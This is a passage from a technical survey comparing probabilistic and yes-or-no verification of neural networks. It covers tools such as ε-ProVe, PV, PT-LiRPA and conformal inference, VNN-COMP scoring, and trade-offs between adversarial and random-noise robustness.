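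In practice, the lists covered much more. For ACAS Xu network 2,7, ε-ProVe took 24 seconds to list 2,165 boxes covering 95.69 percent of the region, compared with a safe share of 97.35 percent estimated by plain sampling. The networks with the most inputs, which steer a robot, have 22 inputs and two hidden layers of 64 neurons. For one of them, the list covered 64.7 percent of the region, compared with an estimated safe share of 67.6 percent.

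Boetius and colleagues report that PV compares favourably with ε-ProVe, even though PV's bounds are certain. This matches the published results for ACAS Xu network 5,8, where PV proved within 10 seconds that at most 4.13 percent of the region violates the property, while ε-ProVe took 27.5 seconds and left 4.85 percent of the region outside its safe boxes. PV's boxes also show where the safe inputs are, so ε-ProVe has little advantage on networks with few inputs.

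### Conformal inference: one guarantee for many outputs

Conformal inference uses samples to find a limit that a quantity stays below for a chosen share of all inputs. It gives each sampled input a score and sorts the scores. As *PCA-DDReach* (2025) describes, it then uses one of the sorted scores as the limit.

If the tool sets the limit to the largest of 4,603 sampled scores, then with 99 percent confidence, at most 0.1 percent of inputs exceed it. The calculation is the same as for samples without errors, with "above the limit" in place of "misclassified". In the two-input network, with h1 + h2 as the score, the largest of 4,603 scores is typically about 0.9996. The true maximum is 1, so a few inputs exceed the limit.

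*Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) applies conformal inference to segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel of an image. Conformal inference can cover all the outputs with one guarantee. Separate guarantees for each pixel would be of little use, because with 10,000 pixels and a 0.1 percent chance of error for each, the chances add up to more than 100 percent, which leaves no guarantee for the image as a whole.

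The simplest version encloses the outputs in a box, but the box is often far too large when the network outputs several scores per pixel. An earlier method trained a small ReLU network to imitate the large one and used NNV to compute the small network's possible outputs. It then enlarged this set by a conformal limit on the difference between the two networks. When many pixels could change, NNV ran out of time or memory.

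The 2025 method encloses a set of sampled outputs in a convex shape instead of using the small network. It adds a final step to the network being verified that moves any output outside this shape back into it. Conformal inference bounds how far the outputs have to move, and the method enlarges the shape by that amount. If one class has the highest score at a pixel throughout the enlarged shape, the method gives that pixel a definite label.

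Hashemi and colleagues tested the method on street scenes and medical images, including cases in which every pixel could change. They report much tighter results than earlier methods for segmentation networks. The method guarantees, with a chosen confidence, that at least a chosen share of inputs lead to outputs within the shape. This guarantee applies only to inputs from the sampled distribution, so it doesn't cover an attacker who picks inputs deliberately.

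### Putting sampled ranges into a verifier

Sampling can also replace part of a verifier's calculation. CROWN's linear bounds depend on a guaranteed range for each hidden neuron, and these ranges become loose in deep networks. PT-LiRPA, introduced in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025), instead runs the network on random inputs, records each neuron's lowest and highest values, and uses these narrower ranges in the usual linear bounds.

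On digit and CIFAR-10 classifiers, PT-LiRPA certified input changes up to 3.31 times as large as earlier probabilistic methods did, with a stated confidence of at least 99 percent. It also returned answers for some competition problems that the leading verifiers had left undecided.

The samples show that few inputs fall outside a recorded range, but not how far outside they fall. Marzari and colleagues recognize this weakness and add limits from extreme value theory, which estimates the true maximum from the largest values observed. This estimate depends on how the values are distributed near the maximum, where there may be no samples.

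The part of the range that random sampling misses can be very large for images. For example, if a neuron adds up the changes to 784 pixels, each of which varies independently by up to ε, its true maximum is 784·ε. The largest value in a million random samples would be only about 79·ε, because positive and negative changes mostly cancel. An attacker can reach the maximum by raising every pixel by ε.

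PT-LiRPA's 99 percent is weaker evidence than PROVERO's because only PT-LiRPA's depends on an assumption about values beyond the samples. The hull method of Li and colleagues also avoids this assumption, since it uses samples only to choose where to cut the region.

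## Why do most verifiers still answer only yes or no?

Most verifiers answer only yes or no because a single misclassified input is enough for an attacker, and a proof that none exists makes counting unnecessary. Guaranteed violation rates also take a lot of computation, and the field's file format and competition don't support them. These reasons matter less when a network faces random noise instead of an attacker, or when every network under comparison has counterexamples.

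### One failure is enough for an attacker

An attacker searches for misclassified inputs rather than finding them by chance, so a very low violation rate may offer little protection. For example, suppose a linear classifier takes 784 input values, each with a weight of 1 or −1. It classifies the original input correctly with a margin of 10, and each value may change by up to 0.1.

An attacker can move every input by 0.1 in the direction that lowers the margin. The margin then falls by 784 × 0.1 = 78.4, to −68.4. Even moving each input by 0.013 would cause an error.

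Random changes mostly cancel out. If the inputs change independently and every value from −0.1 to 0.1 is equally likely, the total shift has a standard deviation of

0.1 × √(784 ÷ 3) ≈ 1.6

An error requires a downward shift of more than 10, or about 6.2 standard deviations. Only about 3 in 10 billion random changes produce one that large. A tester would need about 15 billion random samples for a 99 percent chance of finding an error, while an attacker who knows the weights finds one immediately. The gap widens with more inputs, because the worst shift grows in proportion to the number of inputs and the typical random shift grows only with the square root of that number.

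The rate does matter against a weaker attacker. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, mention attackers who only add random noise. Such an attacker would need about 3 billion attempts on average to fool this classifier.

Attackers can't be the whole explanation, because Reluplex answered only yes or no even for the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, which had no attackers. In control systems, a single exception can break a safety argument without any attacker. One requirement in the cersyve benchmark, which Kaulen and colleagues describe, is that a system in a safe set of states always stays there. The argument works step by step, so the requirement has to hold at every state. A system that had a 0.1 percent chance of leaving the safe set at each step, independently of earlier steps, would have only a 37 percent chance of staying in it for 1,000 steps.

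### A proof makes counting unnecessary

If a verifier proves that a region contains no misclassified input, the violation rate is zero for every distribution over that region, so a count adds information only when the proof fails.

Proofs fail often enough for an error rate to be useful. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 1,182 of the 3,373 main-track properties, and an error rate would show whether such errors are common or extremely rare. It reached no verdict on another 209, for which even an upper limit on the rate, estimated by sampling, would be more informative than "unknown".

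A developer who rejects or retrains any network with a counterexample doesn't need to know the misclassification rate, but a developer who has to choose between several imperfect networks needs it to compare them.

### Guaranteed rates are expensive, but estimates are cheap

Counting violations is #P-complete, and the tools that give guaranteed bounds on the violation rate work best on networks with few inputs. Images are difficult even for approximate methods. Wang and Tsiotras tested a probabilistic verifier based on semidefinite programming, but it ran out of memory or time on their problems.

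But computing time explains only why verifiers don't report guaranteed rates. Random sampling is practical even on very large networks, so a verifier could add an estimated rate whenever it runs out of time. Most verifiers are designed to provide certainty, which a sampled estimate can't give.

Some quantitative tools also end with a yes or no. PROVERO and BaB-prob compare the violation rate with a limit that the user sets. A tool can therefore measure probabilities and still answer yes or no, as long as the limit is above zero.

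### The file format and the competition

A query in VNN-LIB, the competition's property language, describes a counterexample. For the two-input network, its constraints would be that x1 and x2 lie between 0 and 1 and that the wrong class has the higher score.

A new version of the language keeps this design. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) sets out a grammar in which a query consists of a version number, a list of networks and a list of conditions. The conditions combine arithmetic and comparisons with "and" and "or". Users can now refer to several networks, to hidden layers and to specific number formats, but they cannot state a probability distribution or ask for a count. *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) also lists no feature for either.

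The format does shape the problems that researchers work on. Kaulen and colleagues reproduce several benchmark descriptions in which the designers changed a network to fit it:

- The power-grid benchmark needs trigonometric functions, which VNN-LIB doesn't support, so its designers built them into the network.
- The designers of LinearizeNN added a connection that copies the inputs to the outputs, because the property compares the two.
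- One of the database networks was originally a tree of small networks, and the designers trained a single larger one instead.

The format hinders counting less than these examples suggest. A query already defines the set of misclassified inputs, so a tool could measure that set by treating all inputs as equally likely. For the two-input network at t = 0.75, the same file would then give a rate of 14.1 percent. Wang and Tsiotras turned competition problems into probabilistic ones by adding normally distributed noise. The community lacks an agreed way to write down the noise and to report a rate with its uncertainty.

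Scoring gives developers little reason to create one. A tool that showed a violation rate to be below 0.1 percent with 99 percent confidence would earn no points for it. It would do better to report "robust". With 10 points for a correct answer and a penalty of 150 for a wrong one, guessing pays on average if fewer than one in 16 guesses is wrong. In 2025, SobolBox's 1,122 credited "robust" answers, which rest on sampling, were worth 11,220 points before rescaling. Its 55 incorrect results cost 8,250. (This is the count without numerical tolerance. With it, the penalties would have been far larger than the gains.)

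Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools seem to be converging on bound propagation with branch and bound on GPUs. Their long-term ideas for the competition include requiring proofs for "robust" verdicts, but not measuring misclassification rates.

Other software builds on the same kind of query. Vehicle lets users write properties in a more readable language and passes them to a verifier. Its *Verifying a specification* describes verifiers as tools that search for inputs satisfying all the constraints in a query. The commercial package MATLAB has been able to run α,β-CROWN since the first release of 2026. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* shows how to check whether an aircraft network advises "clear of conflict" whenever the intruder is far away. The function it uses takes the network, limits on the inputs and the expected answer,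 and returns a verdict.

Reluplex appeared three years before the first competition, and its developers came from research on logic solvers, which answer "sat" or "unsat". The shared format and the competition therefore can't explain how the yes-or-no question began, but they are a better explanation for why later tools kept it.

### Where a verdict isn't enough

A yes-or-no answer can't rank networks that all fail the robustness check. Zhang and colleagues, who built the counter BNNQuanalyst for binarized networks, argue that in many practical applications a misclassified input "almost surely exists", which makes a yes-or-no answer less meaningful. Webb and colleagues give the example of a network that recognizes objects in the path of a self-driving car. Training it to be perfectly robust is almost certainly infeasible, but the manufacturer still has to decide whether it is safe enough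 to use.

Wang and colleagues provide evidence for this in tests of twelve image classifiers. When each pixel could change by up to 16/255, the attack AutoAttack left at most 0.02 percent of each network's correct answers intact. An existence verifier would therefore return "not robust" for almost every image. Under uniform random noise of the same size, the networks differed considerably, and the share of answers that stayed correct ranged from 83.5 to 97.2 percent across them.

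An existence verifier can still rank networks by the largest ε at which each is robust, but this distance is a poor guide to how common errors are. In the linear example, the distance is only 0.013, yet random changes eight times as large almost never cause an error.

For random faults and sensor noise, what matters is the error rate. If a camera sends the linear classifier 30 images a second, always with a margin of 10 and with fresh noise in every image, the classifier would make an error about once every three and a half years. With 1,000 such cameras, there would be an error about every 30 hours. Whether the rate is acceptable depends on how the classifier is used, and the verdict "not robust" doesn't help anyone decide that.

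*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) makes a similar argument about training. It calls training against worst-case changes overly conservative and proposes robustness to most changes instead of all.

### A rate depends on the choice of noise

The usual reply is that a rate is only as meaningful as the distribution used to compute it. The linear classifier shows how much the rate can depend on the choice of distribution. In every row below, each input changes by at most 0.1.

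| How the inputs change | Weights | Chance of an error |
|---|---|---|
| independently and at random | any mix of 1 and −1 | about 3 in 10 billion |
| all by the same random amount | half 1, half −1 | 0 |
| all by the same random amount | all 1 | 43.6 percent |
| each by 0.1 in the worst direction | any mix of 1 and −1 | 100 percent |

Changing all the inputs by the same amount is like making an image brighter or darker. Real disturbances often affect many pixels together. Wang and colleagues mention temperature drift, which can affect a whole camera image equally; motion blur, which depends on an object's speed; and noise that is stronger in dark areas. Independent uniform noise on each pixel describes none of these. Wang and colleagues call the uniform and Gaussian distributions common in this research "merely illustrative" and add that users often can't justify a better choice.

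When a network has few inputs, its violation rate under uniform noise can still give a useful bound for other kinds of noise. If the real distribution is never more than k times as dense as the uniform one, the real violation rate is at most k times the uniform rate. If five independent inputs each have a density of at most twice the uniform one, k is 2^5 = 32. After an hour, the tool PV had shown that ACAS Xu network 4,9 violates its property on at most 0.29 percent of the region, so the real rate under this assumption would be at most 9.3 percent. With 784 pixels at the same density ratio per pixel, k would be 2^784 and the bound would be useless.

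Wang and colleagues instead search for an unfavourable distribution. They train a small model to generate noise within the allowed range that causes as many errors as possible. The model draws coarse patterns from a mixture of normal distributions and enlarges them to the size of the image, so neighbouring pixels change together. The table shows the percentage of answers that stayed correct for one CIFAR-10 classifier. The four versions of the learned noise differ in whether it may depend on the image, its correct class, both or neither.

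| Largest change per pixel | Uniform noise | Learned noise, four versions | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 99.7 | 95.6 to 98.7 | 34.9 |
| 8/255 | 99.3 | 86.5 to 95.0 | 6.3 |
| 16/255 | 97.3 | 64.9 to 84.2 | 0.05 |

The most harmful learned noise caused 13 to 19 times as many errors as uniform noise, so the error rate under uniform noise can be far lower than the rate under other noise. The learned noise isn't guaranteed to be the worst case either. In theory, noise that may depend on both the image and its class can do at least as much harm as noise that depends only on the class. In the experiment it did less, so the search hadn't found the worst distribution.

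Wang and colleagues also prove that if the search may use any distribution, it can put all the probability on a single counterexample, which gives the same result as a worst-case attack. A yes-or-no verifier is therefore a reasonable choice for a user who knows only the limits of the noise.

The worst-case approach also relies on a choice, because the user has to pick ε. Choosing a distribution requires more knowledge than choosing a range, but a user with measurements from real sensors may have that knowledge.

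### Attacks and random noise on the same networks

In *PRBench*, the largest comparison of the two kinds of robustness, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained 229 networks with 13 methods. The results below are for one CIFAR-10 architecture, in percent. The noise columns cover only images that the network classifies correctly without noise, while the attack column covers all test images.

| Training | Correct without noise | Correct under AutoAttack | Still correct, noise up to 0.03 | Still correct, noise up to 0.12 |
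|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9 | 0.0 | 97.6 | 47.1 |
| With random noise | 94.2 | 0.0 | 99.1 | 70.5 |
| Against PGD attacks | 83.8 | 46.3 | 99.6 | 94.9 |
| AT-PR | 86.4 | 44.0 | 99.7 | 95.5 |

AT-PR trains on misclassified inputs that are surrounded by as many other misclassified inputs as possible, with the aim of lowering the violation rate.

AutoAttack succeeded on every image with the ordinary network. Yet for about 90 percent of the images that this network classified correctly, it also correctly classified at least 99 percent of the versions with noise up to 0.03. A verifier that reports only whether a misclassified input exists would give this network the same result as one that fails under almost any noise.

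Zhang and colleagues conclude that training against attacks also improves robustness to random noise, but training with random noise does almost nothing against strong attacks. They cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need for separate training methods that target the rate. If this is right, developers who focus on the worst case also get most of the benefit for random noise.

The table shows that the benefit isn't entirely free, because training against attacks lowers accuracy. Multiplying the accuracy by the share that stays correct gives the percentage of all images that the network gets right both with and without noise:

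| Training | Noise up to 0.03 | Noise up to 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.6 | 44.6 |
| With random noise | 93.3 | 66.4 |
| Against PGD attacks | 83.5 | 79.5 |
| AT-PR | 86.1 | 82.4 |

For weak noise, the ordinary network is a better choice than the one trained against attacks, even though it fails every worst-case test. For strong noise, the network trained against attacks is better. AT-PR does better than PGD training at both levels but takes about five times as long to train.

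Researchers also continue to develop training methods for the rate. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, prove a lower limit on the share of correct answers under noise. In simplified form, it is

1 − (average loss under noise) ÷ (smallest loss of any misclassified input)

The loss here is cross-entropy, the −ln of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. When the network misclassifies an input, that probability is at most one half, so the loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. An average loss of 0.05 therefore guarantees that at least 92.8 percent of answers are correct.

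Their method trains on adversarial examples but gives less weight to the most extreme ones. They report that it consistently improves robustness to random noise and that the same weighting can help ordinary PGD training.

### Rates and proofs in safety standards

Safety engineers usually work with rates. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) associates worst-case robustness with security and probabilistic robustness with safety and reliability. For a system that runs continuously, such as flight control, engineers usually measure failures per unit of time. For one that acts only when needed, such as the emergency shutdown of a nuclear plant, they usually measure the probability of failure per demand. Zhao cites the industrial safety standard IEC 61508, which sets acceptable limits based on how critical the system is.

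Meeting other requirements takes something closer to a proof. ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023), a standard on formal methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks, states that statistical analysis can demonstrate that a system keeps its performance under varying conditions, but that proving it requires some form of formal analysis. The aerospace company Collins, which contributed a benchmark to the competition, writes that assessing robustness is a crucial step in demonstrating "the absence of unintended functionalities", but a low violation rate doesn't demonstrate that absence.

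A violation rate from one of these tools usually covers small changes to a single input, so it is also not yet a failure rate for a whole system. Zhao explains that engineers would have to average such rates over the inputs the system will receive in use, weighted by how often each occurs, and then account for the rest of the system. For example, a backup sensor that catches 99 percent of the network's errors would reduce the failure rate a hundredfold, but the reduction is much smaller if glare blinds the backup and the network's own sensor at once. Zhao calls a rigorous method for this calculation an open research question.
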